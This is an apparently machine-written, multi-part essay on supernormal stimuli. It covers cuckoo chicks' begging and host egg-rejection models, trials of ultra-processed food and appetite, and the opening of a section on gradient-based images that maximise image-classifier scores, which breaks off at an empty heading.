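The cuckoo may sound like several chicks instead of one exceptionally hungry chick because several chicks can use more food than one. Parents gain nothing by responding to a single chick's begging beyond the greatest need it could have. If their response levels off at that point, exaggerating one chick's hunger can get the cuckoo only so much food, but sounding like more chicks raises the limit.

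Reed warbler chicks could presumably benefit from calling faster too, but a chick that called at the cuckoo's rate would spend all the extra energy itself while its siblings took part of the extra food. A cuckoo that has emptied the nest doesn't have to share. Brown-headed cowbirds, which are American parasites, leave the host's chicks alive. Kilner and two colleagues found that these chicks help a cowbird chick attract more food, which may be why it does not throw them out.

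### Extra mouths and redder mouths

Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species that also grows up alone, makes up for the missing gapes with a visual signal. Its chicks have a patch of bare yellow skin on each wing. *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda, 2005) describes the patch as very similar in colour to the chick's own gape. Tanaka and Ueda painted the patches black to test their effect, and Live Science's *Murder and Deceit* reports that the painted chicks got less food. The patches only roughly resemble open mouths, but the nests are fairly dark.

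The wing patch adds apparent mouths, so it doesn't show whether hosts prefer a mouth that is redder or brighter than normal. In a 1999 study, David Noble and colleagues tested for that preference by reddening the gapes of host chicks. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave the red-mouthed chicks no more food than their nestmates. Reed warblers also brought no more food when their whole brood had reddened gapes. Although the cuckoo chick's red gape is one of its most conspicuous features, it is therefore a poor candidate for a supernormal stimulus in these three species.

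These tests used colours that looked right to people. Birds have a type of photoreceptor that humans lack, so two reds that look the same to us may look different to a robin. *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* therefore reopened the question by modelling how hosts see the mouths and wing patches of hawk-cuckoos. A visual model can show only that a colour stands out to hosts, so an experiment would still be needed to test whether it brings in more food.

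Even the cuckoo chick's begging calls may not make every bird bring more food. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played recordings at barn swallow nests in north-eastern China, where cuckoos seldom parasitize swallows. They expected cuckoo calls to increase feeding, but males fed their chicks less often during these calls than during silence or swallow calls. Females also fed less often when the calls came from cuckoos raised by Oriental reed warblers, the local cuckoos' main host.

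The experiment has weaknesses. The swallow calls did not reliably change feeding either, so adding sound may be a poor way to imitate hungrier chicks in this species. The cuckoo calls were also a few decibels quieter than the swallow calls, and the recording of a cuckoo from a swallow nest came from only one chick. Still, the result counts against the idea that cuckoo calls are irresistible to all birds. Tian and colleagues cite other experiments in which the calls of shiny cowbirds, another parasite, increased feeding both by house wrens, which are hosts, and by great tits, which are not. Some begging calls evidently increase feeding by birds that have no history with the parasite, but this has to be tested in each species.

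### What a mistake costs

Hosts that can recognise a cuckoo egg may still do better to leave it alone. A host can make two mistakes, keeping a cuckoo's egg or throwing out one of its own, and the best rule depends on how often each mistake occurs and how much harm it does. Davies (1996) notes in *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism* that reed warblers sometimes remove their own eggs and keep the cuckoo's.

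Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, compares a bird that accepts every egg with one that tries to reject cuckoo eggs. Let *p* be the chance of parasitism and *x* the clutch size. An accepter raises *x* young if it escapes parasitism and none if it does not, so its average is (1 − p)x. A rejecter removes the cuckoo's egg with probability *r*. It then keeps its clutch, minus the egg that the laying cuckoo usually removes and an average of *b* eggs that it breaks itself. But in a nest without a cuckoo egg, it throws out one of its own eggs with probability *e*. Its average is

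pr(x − 1 − b) + (1 − p)(x − e)

The two strategies do equally well when

e = pr(x − 1 − b) / (1 − p)

Field data from Wicken Fen in England give *r* = 0.19 for an egg that mimics the warbler's and *b* = 0.3. With a clutch of four and a parasitism rate of 1%, the break-even error rate is 0.0052, so a warbler that wrongly removes an egg from more than about one unparasitised clutch in 193 would do better to accept every egg. At the 9% parasitism rate Lindholm reports for Wicken Fen, the break-even rate is about one clutch in 20.

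A host can also make its rule more or less strict. The acceptance threshold is the degree of difference beyond which it rejects an egg, and Rodriguez-Girones and Lotem (1999), in *How to detect a cuckoo egg*, use signal-detection theory, a mathematical treatment of decisions from uncertain evidence, to analyse this kind of problem. Here is an invented example. A host is looking at one doubtful egg. Its own eggs vary around a difference score of 0 and cuckoo eggs around 2, both following bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Keeping a cuckoo egg costs three young, and removing an egg of its own costs one. The best threshold is the score at which the expected costs of keeping and removing the egg are equal:

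| Chance that the egg is a cuckoo's | Reject above | Own eggs rejected | Cuckoo eggs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.75 | 0.3% | 77% |
| 9% | 1.61 | 5% | 35% |
| 25% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |

The host's eyesight is the same in every row. A biologist who saw only the bird's behaviour in the first row might conclude that it could hardly tell the eggs apart, even though it was making the best use of what it could see.

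Lindholm found this difference between ability and behaviour in British reed warblers. Populations with lower parasitism rates accepted model cuckoo eggs more often. At Llangorse Lake in Wales, where none of 329 nests had a cuckoo egg, some birds hammered at the solid model up to 100 times in half an hour. Birds there that pecked the model were no more likely to reject it than to accept it, whereas those that pecked it at Wicken Fen went on to reject it. The Llangorse birds were significantly more likely to reject a real egg painted brown, which is easier to break than the model.

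British reed warblers move around too much for strong genetic differences between these populations to be likely, so Lindholm suggests that individual birds adjust their behaviour to the local risk of parasitism. The evidence for this is mixed. Showing the Llangorse birds a stuffed cuckoo did not make them reject more eggs, even with recorded calls over many days, though an earlier experiment at Wicken Fen had found an effect. A more recent field study, *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, found that hosts sometimes recognised a foreign egg without ejecting it.

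### Learning what belongs in the nest

Many hosts appear to learn what their eggs look like during their first breeding attempt, much as a young bird learns to recognise its parent by imprinting. At first they must tolerate a range of eggs because they do not yet know how much their own vary, but later they can narrow that range. This theory predicts that first-time breeders will accept more cuckoo eggs than experienced birds.

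The timing varies between species. Oriental reed warblers reject most eggs that differ clearly from their own even before they have laid any that season, according to *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*. They accepted every egg from another female of their species, including before laying. They may have an inborn or remembered template of a suitable egg, or may keep any egg that could plausibly be theirs because the risk of removing their own is too great. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

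Hosts can also learn from parasitism. For *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues added foreign eggs to the nests of grey bushchats in south-western China. The birds rejected 93.3% of white munia eggs but only 5.56% of blue model eggs. After rejecting a munia egg, however, they rejected most of the blue ones. Engineers try something similar when they train a reward model on answers that previously fooled it.

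In the American robin, too, experience affects later decisions about foreign eggs. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* combines an experiment on this with a model of host-parasite coevolution. As learning becomes more important in the model, hosts evolve stricter thresholds for accepting eggs, and parasites evolve eggs that mimic the host's more closely. The contest continues because better detection also favours the parasites whose eggs are hardest to detect.

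A bird that learns to recognize its eggs from its first nest can make a mistake that biologists call misimprinting. If that nest contains a cuckoo egg, the bird may learn to treat both kinds of egg as its own. It will then accept similar cuckoo eggs later. It will also accept its own eggs, because it saw them in the first nest, so at worst it does no better than a bird that never learned.

Arnon Lotem pointed out in 1993 that learning to recognize chicks is riskier for a host than learning to recognize eggs. A common cuckoo chick removes all the host's own young before the host can learn what they look like, so the host has only the cuckoo to learn from. A host with a cuckoo in its first nest would learn that its young look like cuckoos, and would later reject its own chicks.

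A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Let *B* be the value of a healthy brood, *S* the amount a host saves by rejecting a cuckoo chick, and *p* the chance of parasitism in any nest. With probability 1 − *p*, the host learns correctly and saves *S* whenever a later nest contains a cuckoo. With probability *p*, it learns to accept the cuckoo and loses *B* whenever a later nest contains its own young. Compared with a bird that accepts every chick, its average gain per later nest is

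(1 − p)pS − p(1 − p)B = p(1 − p)(S − B)

Learning benefits the host only if *S* is larger than *B*, however common cuckoos are. That is unlikely, because the brood is already dead when the host rejects the cuckoo chick, so the host saves only time and effort and perhaps gains a chance to nest again. Accepting every chick can therefore be the better rule, even though it looks like a gross failure of recognition.

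The argument suggests that hosts should be more likely to recognise parasitic chicks when their own young survive beside them. *When will rejection of parasite nestlings by hosts* finds that learned recognition can benefit hosts in that case, but notes that hosts of such parasites generally do not reject chicks. Kilner and Naomi Langmore discovered that some Australian hosts do reject cuckoo chicks, which Kilner told Sridhar was a complete shock. Lotem's model explains why one way of learning would be dangerous, but it does not rule out recognition that a bird inherits or acquires in some other way.

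### Distance or direction?

Biologists have usually assumed that hosts reject an egg if it differs enough from their own, in any direction. Hanley, Grim and colleagues tested this in 82 European blackbird nests and 52 American robin nests (*Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration*, 2017). They put one painted egg in each nest and waited up to six days to see whether the host rejected it. They painted some eggs in colours from the natural range of bird eggs, which runs from blue-green to brown, and others in colours from green to purple, a range that does not occur in natural eggs. They measured colour differences in units of the smallest difference a bird could notice in ideal conditions.

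A distance rule predicts that hosts will reject an egg that is much bluer than their own as readily as one that is much browner. Neither species did so:

| Host | Rejection of browner eggs | Rejection of more blue-green eggs |
|---|---|---|
| European blackbird | 87% | 66% |
| American robin | 78% | 0.4% |

A direction rule explained the blackbirds' responses about four times better than a distance rule did, and the robins' responses more than 200,000 times better. Position on the green-to-purple range did not predict rejection in either species.

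This resembles the effect of training against an unrewarded stimulus. Brown-headed cowbirds parasitise robins and lay browner eggs, so their eggs differ from a robin's in the direction that matters to the robin. The overlap model would produce the same kind of bias if the host's egg were S+ and the parasite's S−. The model also implies a gap in the robin's defence, since a robin will keep an egg far bluer than its own. This does the robin no harm as long as no parasite lays such an egg, so the bias is a hidden preference. The blackbird is harder to explain because its parasites' eggs could be either bluer or browner than its own.

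Hanley and colleagues suggest that brown may be a supernormal stimulus for rejection, which goes further than the robin data. The fitted curve is so steep that robins should reject an egg as brown as a cowbird's almost every time, so an even browner egg could hardly be rejected more often. The experiment shows that robins have a one-sided detector, but not that they respond more strongly to exaggerated brown than to a real parasite's egg.

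Other hosts vary in which egg colours they reject. In *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure‐Winged Magpies (Cyanopica cyanus) Across China*, the magpies rejected red and blue model eggs at similarly high rates. The paper lists chalk-browed mockingbirds and common redstarts among the species that, like robins, are more likely to reject brown eggs than blue ones. But barn swallows, green-backed tits and bush warblers tolerate brown or reddish eggs more than other colours. *Coevolution in Action* describes parrotbills that lay either blue or white eggs. Hanley and colleagues think that such hosts may reject eggs that differ from their own in either direction. A host's recognition rule therefore seems to depend on which parasites it has faced, though nobody has reconstructed that history well enough to test this across all these species.

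### How strong a parasite's signal can become

An exaggerated signal can also help a host identify a parasite. Øistein Holen and colleagues analysed this in 2001 with game theory, the mathematics of strategies whose success depends on what others do. In their model, hosts accept a parasite only if its signal is below a limit that depends on how common parasites are. If the signal strength that suits parasites best is below this limit, the only stable outcome is that parasites use it and hosts accept every signaller. If it is above the limit, hosts that reject the strongest signallers can spread through the population.

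Take 10,000 nests, of which 1% contain a parasite, and suppose that 2% of the host's own broods beg as strongly as the parasite does. A host rule of rejecting every brood that begs this strongly would remove 100 parasites and 198 of the hosts' own broods, a bad bargain. If parasites occupied 10% of nests, the same rule would remove 1,000 parasites and only 180 broods. It could also become worthwhile without any rise in parasitism if the parasites begged harder. At a strength that only 0.2% of host broods reach, the rule would remove 100 parasites and about 20 broods. (These figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning and do not come from the model.)

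Supernormal signals are therefore stable only while parasites are rare enough. A common cuckoo chick gets no more food from reed warblers than a brood of their own would, which is consistent with such a limit. But the parents' limited time to find food could produce the same result without any risk of rejection.

### How hosts make themselves harder to exploit

The fork-tailed drongo, an African songbird, lays eggs that vary greatly from one female to another, from white to reddish-brown and from plain to heavily blotched. Each female lays the same type throughout her life, so her eggs carry a kind of signature. The African cuckoo has evolved almost the same range of eggs. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, found that the average background colours of the two species' eggs differ too little for a drongo to see. But a cuckoo lays its egg in one particular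 drongo's nest, and most drongos' eggs look different from that egg.

To learn how drongos choose, Lund and colleagues exchanged one egg in each of 114 nests for another drongo's egg. The owners rejected 76 of them. The best predictor of rejection combined five measures of the egg's pattern into a single distance:

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²)

where each *d* is the difference between the foreign egg and the host's on one measure. The researchers then simulated 1,000 cuckoo eggs arriving in randomly chosen drongo nests and predicted that drongos would reject 93.7%. If every drongo and every cuckoo laid the average egg of its species, the predicted rate would be only 35.9%. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample contained only 28 cuckoo eggs and the distance explained less than a third of the variation in drongos' decisions. The contrast between the two rates is more reliable,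 and it comes from the variety of the eggs, since the simulated drongos used the same rule in both cases.

This rule also differs from the one that governs feeding. When a reed warbler decides how much food to bring, a cuckoo chick's rapid calling can make up for its single gape. When a drongo judges an egg, a surplus in one feature cannot cancel a shortage in another, because a mismatch in either direction adds to the total distance. Exaggerating a feature beyond the host's own value therefore makes an egg easier to reject, though a close copy can still be accepted.

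Hosts can check several cues and give them different weights. In *Which egg features predict egg rejection responses in American robins?*, robins accepted all the model eggs that resembled their own. They rejected 68% of models that differed only in having spots, 37% that differed only in background colour and 16% that differed only in size. These results suggest that one difference can be enough for rejection, although an earlier study had concluded that robins need at least two.

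Egg signatures can partly replace careful discrimination. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared three hosts of the cuckoo finch, an African parasite, and found that the more a host's eggs varied between females, the less discriminating it was. When eggs differ greatly between females, even a crude comparison exposes most forgeries. Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, found that hosts make a foreign egg stand out by increasing either the consistency of eggs within a clutch or the differences between clutches.

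Chicks may have signatures too. Attisano (2026) summarises five papers, published between 2018 and 2025, on a cuckoo and its host in New Caledonia. The host's nestlings vary in colour, which Attisano interprets as a defence that makes it harder for a cuckoo chick to resemble them. This is another exception to the view that evicting cuckoos are safe once they hatch.

Reed warblers will accept any chick that an experimenter puts in the nest, but some desert a cuckoo before it is ready to leave. They respond to how long they have been caring for the nest, and a cuckoo needs care for longer than their own young do. This defence does not require them to know what a cuckoo looks like. Experiments have shown that neither the presence of a single chick nor the effort of feeding it triggers desertion. Faster calling can bring a cuckoo more food each day, but it does not change how long the parents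 have already been caring for the nest.

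## Engineered food and human appetite, 1970s to 2026

A food company can change a recipe in an afternoon, test it on a panel of tasters and keep the version they like best, whereas a cuckoo's begging call can improve only over generations of cuckoos. Researchers can also measure any harm from the food by tracking how much people eat and how their weight changes.

In *Supernormal Stimuli*, the psychologist Deirdre Barrett argues that human food instincts developed when the things we crave were rare necessities, and that evolution has not kept pace since. She writes that animals mostly meet supernormal stimuli when experimenters build them, but humans make their own, including very sugary drinks and French fries. The analogy with Tinbergen's animals is not enough to establish whether a French fry affects people the way a giant egg affects a bird, but experiments with food can provide better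 evidence.

### The most liked amount of sugar

Howard Moskowitz, an American psychologist who turned from taste research to product development, popularised the term "bliss point" for the amount of sugar, salt or fat at which people like a product most. To find it, a developer makes several versions that differ in one ingredient, asks people to rate each one, and fits a curve to the average ratings. In an invented example, tasters give a drink 5 out of 9 when it contains 6% sugar, 7 when it contains 10% and 6 when it contains 14%. If *s* is the percentage of sugar, the curve through these points is roughly

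liking = 7 + 0.125(s − 10) − 0.094(s − 10)²

Liking peaks at about 10.7% sugar. Above that, the drink keeps tasting sweeter, but people like it less. Liking for sugar therefore differs from the rats' response to noise, which kept rising past the rewarded level. The peak can also fall within the natural range. A typical cola is about 11% sugar and grapes are about 16%, so sweetness alone is a poor reason to call a soft drink supernormal.

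The best amount of one ingredient can depend on the others. According to *The battle over "food addiction"*, adding sugar makes people of normal weight like fatty foods considerably more, and tests of increasing fat content found no point at which liking stopped rising. A developer who looked for the best amount of sugar in a low-fat recipe could therefore miss a better-liked recipe with more of both.

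### Learning what a flavour is worth

Appetite depends both on how much an animal likes a flavour at the first sip and on what its body learns about the flavour's effects. In a typical experiment, a rat drinks water with one flavour while a tube delivers sugar to its stomach, and at other times drinks water with another flavour while the tube delivers plain water. It later prefers the first flavour even when neither comes with sugar.

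Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, review evidence that such learning depends on signals from the gut and from the body's use of glucose, and that signals from fat and sugar travel by different routes. People learn in a similar way. The response of two brain regions to a cue that predicted energy depended on how much the drink had raised blood glucose, not on how much people said they liked it.

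A simple learning rule shows what happens when sweetness and calories come apart. Let *V* be the value an animal attaches to a sweet taste and *E* the energy that follows. After each drink, the animal corrects part of its error:

V_new = V_old + α(E − V_old)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. *V* settles around the average of *E*. If sweet drinks always supply 150 kilocalories (kcal), it settles at 150. If half of them contain an artificial sweetener and no energy, it settles around 75, which is too high for the diet drinks and too low for the sugared ones. A detector that goes on learning can thus lower its valuation of a cue that has become unreliable, but unless it finds another cue, such as the label on the can, it will still misjudge both drinks.

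Whether this happens in people is uncertain. Perszyk and colleagues describe the idea that sweeteners disturb metabolism in this way as a proposal. A 2018 study by Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. Participants judged the energy density (calories per gram) of fatty foods more accurately than that of foods containing carbohydrate. The researchers suggested that artificial sweeteners might be the reason, but did not test this.

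### Fat and carbohydrate together

FoodNavigator's *Fat-carb combo intensifies brain reward signals and triggers overeating* (2018) describes a 2018 study that tested whether people value fat and carbohydrate more in combination. Forty volunteers bid against a computer for snacks while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The snacks were high in fat (such as cheese and salami), high in carbohydrate (such as crackers and gummy sweets), or high in both (such as chocolate-chip cookies). People bid most for the snacks that combined the two, although they liked all three kinds about equally and the portions contained similar amounts of energy. Activity in reward areas of the brain also followed the bids more closely for the combined snacks.

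Perszyk and colleagues found that people valued snacks combining fat and carbohydrate more than carbohydrate snacks by an average of 1.10 standard deviations, and more than fat snacks by 0.54. If these differences follow a bell curve across people, about 86% of them valued the combination above carbohydrate and about 70% valued it above fat.

Perszyk and colleagues repeated the auction with 60 Americans, half of them of healthy weight and half overweight or obese. Participants could bid up to $5 for each of 36 snacks, all in 120 kcal portions. Since the calories were fixed, a snack with more fat generally had less carbohydrate. Under cue summation, a snack that was half fat and half carbohydrate would be worth the average of the two pure ones, but the healthy-weight group valued it more highly. However, this group did not bid significantly more for the combination than for fat alone, and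 in the overweight group the type of snack made no significant difference to bids. The effect has appeared in two countries, but it is smaller than the word "supra-additive", which both studies use, might suggest.

Rats behave similarly. *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats* found that a mixture of the fat and carbohydrate in a snack food made rats eat as much as the snack itself did, but neither did so alone.

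Dana Small, the senior author of both auction studies, gives an evolutionary reason for the effect. In Hathaway (2018), *Fat and carb combo creates stronger food craving*, she says that breast milk is the only natural food high in both fat and carbohydrate, and that infants need to learn to suckle. The figures in FoodNavigator show what a snack exaggerates on this account:

| | Fat | Carbohydrate | Energy per 100 g | Share of that energy from carbohydrate |
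|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast milk | 3.5% | 7% | about 60 kcal | 47% |
| Typical processed snack | 24% | 57% | about 440 kcal | 51% |

(The last two columns assume 9 kcal per gram of fat and 4 per gram of carbohydrate, and ignore protein.) Breast milk and the snack have almost the same balance of fat and carbohydrate, but the snack is more than seven times as concentrated. If breast milk is the natural object, the snack exaggerates its concentration while keeping roughly the same ratio of fat to carbohydrate. However, nobody in these studies bid for breast milk, so the studies cannot show that a cookie gets a stronger response than the food it supposedly imitates.

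### Two trials of whole diets

To study how much people eat over weeks, which bids for snacks do not show, researchers have mostly compared diets using Nova, a Brazilian system that classifies food by how processed it is. Its most processed category, ultra-processed food, covers products made industrially from food extracts and additives, including sweets, many breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread.

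For *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) kept 20 adults in a hospital research ward for four weeks. Each person ate ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for two weeks, in random order. The researchers served each person about twice as much food as they needed, told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted, and weighed the leftovers. As served, the two diets had similar amounts of energy, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

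People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost the same amount on the other. The extra energy came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed. Yet participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant, and they reported similar hunger and fullness on both diets.

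The British trial, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the difference persists when both diets follow official nutritional advice. It recruited 55 overweight or obese adults in England who normally got at least half their energy from ultra-processed food. Couriers delivered all their food to their homes for two eight-week periods, one on each diet, with four weeks between. Participants lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one.

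An ultra-processed diet can lead to weight loss if it is better than what people ate before. People still lost more weight on the minimally processed diet, and they reported eating 327 kcal a day less on it. They also rated its flavour lower and found it more trouble to prepare. Ten people dropped out while on it, and none did while on the ultra-processed diet. People may eat less when they like the food less and it takes more effort to prepare, even if the alternative is not extraordinary.

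### Density, speed and choice

Hall and colleagues matched the ultra-processed and unprocessed meals for energy density only if drinks were counted. The ultra-processed food was low in fibre, so they served it with drinks containing a dissolved fibre supplement. The drinks added weight to the meals but probably did little to fill people up. The solid ultra-processed food was about 85% denser in energy than the solid unprocessed food.

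People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, at 37 grams a minute compared with 30. They consumed 48 calories a minute compared with 31, an increase of 55%. This increase is the product of faster eating (a factor of about 1.23) and more calories per gram (about 1.26), so the two contributed almost equally.

Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of eating speed in a Dutch trial, reported in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*. They gave 41 adults two diets for two weeks each. Both were about 95% ultra-processed and equally well liked, but one consisted of foods whose texture makes people eat slowly. Participants ate 369 kcal a day less on that diet, and their ratings of hunger and fullness hardly differed between the two. The slower diet also contained less fat, but adjusting for this only reduced the difference to about 310 kcal.

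The difference in intake between two ultra-processed diets was thus more than two-thirds as large as the difference Hall found between processed and unprocessed food. *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life* concludes that texture and eating rate may explain part of the effect people attribute to processing, and cites an experiment in which texture also affected intake from minimally processed meals. An 11-day trial, *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, found that people who ate less at slower meals did not compensate by eating more later.

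Protein may also matter. If people eat until they have had enough protein, they will eat more of a diet that contains less of it. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most about half of their result. In *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 young adults ate on average 196 kcal a day less when their ultra-processed food contained 30% protein instead of 13%. They still ate 18% more energy than they used, compared with 32% more on the 13% version.

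Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, used Hall's data to examine which foods people chose from their plates. Participants ate 57% more solid food by weight at unprocessed meals, mostly because they took large helpings of fruit and vegetables and left much of the pasta, steak and cream. Eating speed alone does not easily explain this, since people who eat slowly should eat smaller meals.

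Brunstrom and colleagues attribute it to two tendencies. People combine foods so that a meal gets similar amounts of energy from fat and carbohydrate, and they eat more calories when the balance is more even. They also seek vitamins and minerals, which in unprocessed meals come largely from vegetables and fruit. A statistical model based on the fat-carbohydrate balance and the share of energy from foods with very few calories per gram reproduced 88% of the difference in calories from solid food. But the model describes meals that people had already chosen, so it can't show that either tendency caused them to eat less. The Dutch trial is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the texture themselves. The two findings are compatible, since eating speed could affect calorie intake when foods are equally energy-dense, but have less effect than a large helping of a low-calorie food such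 as spinach.

### The case against the trials

Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake*, argue that research has not shown that processing causes obesity. Their first objection is that definitions of processed food differ. When researchers applied four classifications to the same 7,447 people, Nova and one of the others placed only 28% of them in the same fifth for processed-food intake. They also note that obesity in the United States rose from about 12% to almost 35% between 1980 and 2016, while the share of highly processed food in the diet stayed close to its 1988 level.

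Rutigliani and colleagues report that people on ultra-processed diets gained weight in two feeding trials, stayed the same in two and lost weight in one. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, another 2026 review, finds that feeding trials consistently point towards higher intake and less favourable weight change on ultra-processed food. The findings differ partly because Rutigliani and colleagues look only at weight change on the ultra-processed diet, while the other review compares the two diets. The comparison is a better test of whether one food draws a stronger response than another, but a less favourable weight change can be a smaller loss rather than a gain.

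Rutigliani and colleagues also consider Hall's effect temporary. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, and they calculate that the gap would have closed within another two weeks, which seems too quick. The gap averaged 508 kcal over both weeks and 459 in the second, so it must have been about 557 in the first. At that rate, it would have taken about four more weeks to close, and the decline may not have been linear. The British trial still found a difference in weight after eight weeks, though mainly during the first diet people followed.

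One detail of Hall's trial supports the critics more than the trend does. Participants spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured their energy use, with a set menu for each diet. On those days they ate nearly the same amount on both diets, 2,651 kcal of ultra-processed food and 2,627 kcal of unprocessed food. The effect evidently depends on the particular dishes or the setting, not just on whether the food is ultra-processed.

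### Are these foods supernormal?

Hall and colleagues cite the suggestion that manufacturers engineer ultra-processed foods to have "supernormal appetitive properties". Whether their own trial supports it depends on which response one measures:

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Rated pleasantness | No significant difference |
| Energy eaten | 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet |
| Eating speed | 37 grams a minute for ultra-processed meals, 30 for unprocessed |
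| Weight of solid food eaten at meals | 57% more on the unprocessed diet |

*Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* points out that the trial counts against the label "supernormal" if the word means food that people find exceptionally pleasant. Rutigliani and colleagues add that pleasantness isn't a fixed property of a food, because it varies with culture, age and health. The British participants preferred the flavour of the ultra-processed diet by only about one point on the rating scale, and their overall ratings of the meals did not differ significantly.

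Measured by calories eaten, ultra-processed food does produce the larger response, but its energy density and how fast people eat it could explain much of the difference. Price cannot explain the result of either trial, since the food was free, but it could matter a good deal in shops. In Hall's trial, the ingredients for 2,000 kcal a day cost $106 a week for ultra-processed meals and $151 for unprocessed ones. In the American auction, people bid less for energy-dense snacks, apparently because such snacks are cheap. People may buy a lot of cheap, ready-to-eat food without any unusual craving for it.

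The trials compared average diets, so they also didn't test engineered foods directly against natural ones, as ethologists did with eggs. The reanalysis of Hall's trial gives limited evidence about single foods. Among the larger items on the menu, people finished 93% of the French toast sticks, the highest figure for any ultra-processed item, and 99% of the blueberries. Portions and competing dishes differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they hardly suggest that the ultra-processed foods were much more appealing than natural ones.

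Barrett's label is therefore still a hypothesis. It has most support for mixtures of fat and carbohydrate, where people of healthy weight pay more for the same number of calories without liking the food more. Her remedy looks weaker than her diagnosis. She thinks people can use self-control once they recognise such stimuli, but the Dutch participants felt about equally full on both diets, so they could not easily tell from fullness that they had eaten an extra 369 kcal.

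### When the cue comes apart from the benefit

Food can cause harm without being supernormal, because the cues that drive appetite are not what makes food beneficial. Appetite responds to sweetness, fat, softness and the after-effects of earlier meals, while nourishment depends on what the body lacks at the time. In the conditions that shaped human appetite, these cues usually accompanied nourishment, so appetite would rarely have been a poor guide.

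Reward can diverge from benefit even if the detector is accurate. In the 2018 auction, people's bids rose with the true energy density of the snacks, although not with their own estimates of it, so something in them measured calories fairly well. But calories that help a hungry person do nothing for one who has eaten enough, so an accurate measure of energy can still be a poor guide to benefit. Unlike a gull that misjudges a giant egg, a person eating a fourth cookie may have judged the cookie correctly.

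Artificial sweeteners make food taste sweet while adding little or no energy. Soft foods provide energy with less chewing than usual, which may be why people felt equally full after eating different amounts. A company can produce these effects without intending to. If it keeps the recipes that sell, and sales depend on a cue such as sweetness, nothing in this process preserves the benefit that normally comes with the cue, and overoptimisation can begin.

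Fortification lets people get vitamins without eating vegetables. In Hall's trial, foods with less than 1 kcal per gram supplied 42% of the vitamins and minerals on the unprocessed diet but only 5% on the ultra-processed one, where the richest sources of vitamin A were French toast sticks and pancakes. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that the need for vitamins normally limits calorie intake by making people fill up on foods with few calories per gram, and that fortified food removes this limit. They compare this with pig farming, where farmers once had to supplement soy and corn with pasture to prevent deficiencies. From the late 1940s, farmers could add the nutrients to the feed, and the pigs took in more energy and grew faster.

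The same separation can be useful. Rutigliani and colleagues point out that fortified foods supply iron, folate and calcium that many people would otherwise lack, and that processed products help vegans get enough protein. The Dutch trial suggests that manufacturers could also choose textures that slow eating without changing the flavour. The diet people ate more slowly consisted of ordinary supermarket products, and they liked it just as much.

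## Inputs that drive image classifiers beyond natural images, 2013 to 2026

Anyone with a copy of an image classifier can use a single calculation to find how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, without testing each change separately. Researchers have used this calculation since 2013 to make several kinds of strange images, only some of which are comparable to the giant eggs used as supernormal stimuli in animal experiments.

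### Following the gradient

To find an image that maximises a score, researchers keep the network's weights fixed, unlike in training, and adjust the picture instead. They start from random noise or a photograph, and a program works out the gradient, a list of slopes giving how fast the score would rise as each pixel got brighter. It then moves every pixel a small step uphill:

x_new = x_old + η × (slope of the score at x_old)

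where η sets the size of the step. Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), with slopes of 3 and −2. If η is 0.01, the next image is (0.53, 0.48) and the score rises by about 0.13. The program then recalculates the slopes, which may have changed, and takes another step. If a step would take a pixel past black or white, the program stops it at the limit. Different starting points can lead to different peaks, so *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* used five random starts and took 3,000 steps from each. (A policy in training also climbs a score, but by changing its own weights.)

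Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities. If f_k is the score of label k and there are K labels, the probability of label k is

P_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K))

With two labels, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Researchers call the highest of these probabilities the classifier's confidence. A search can raise the confidence in "fox" by increasing the fox score or by reducing the scores of the other labels, so it favours features that distinguish foxes from everything else on the list.

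### Adversarial examples

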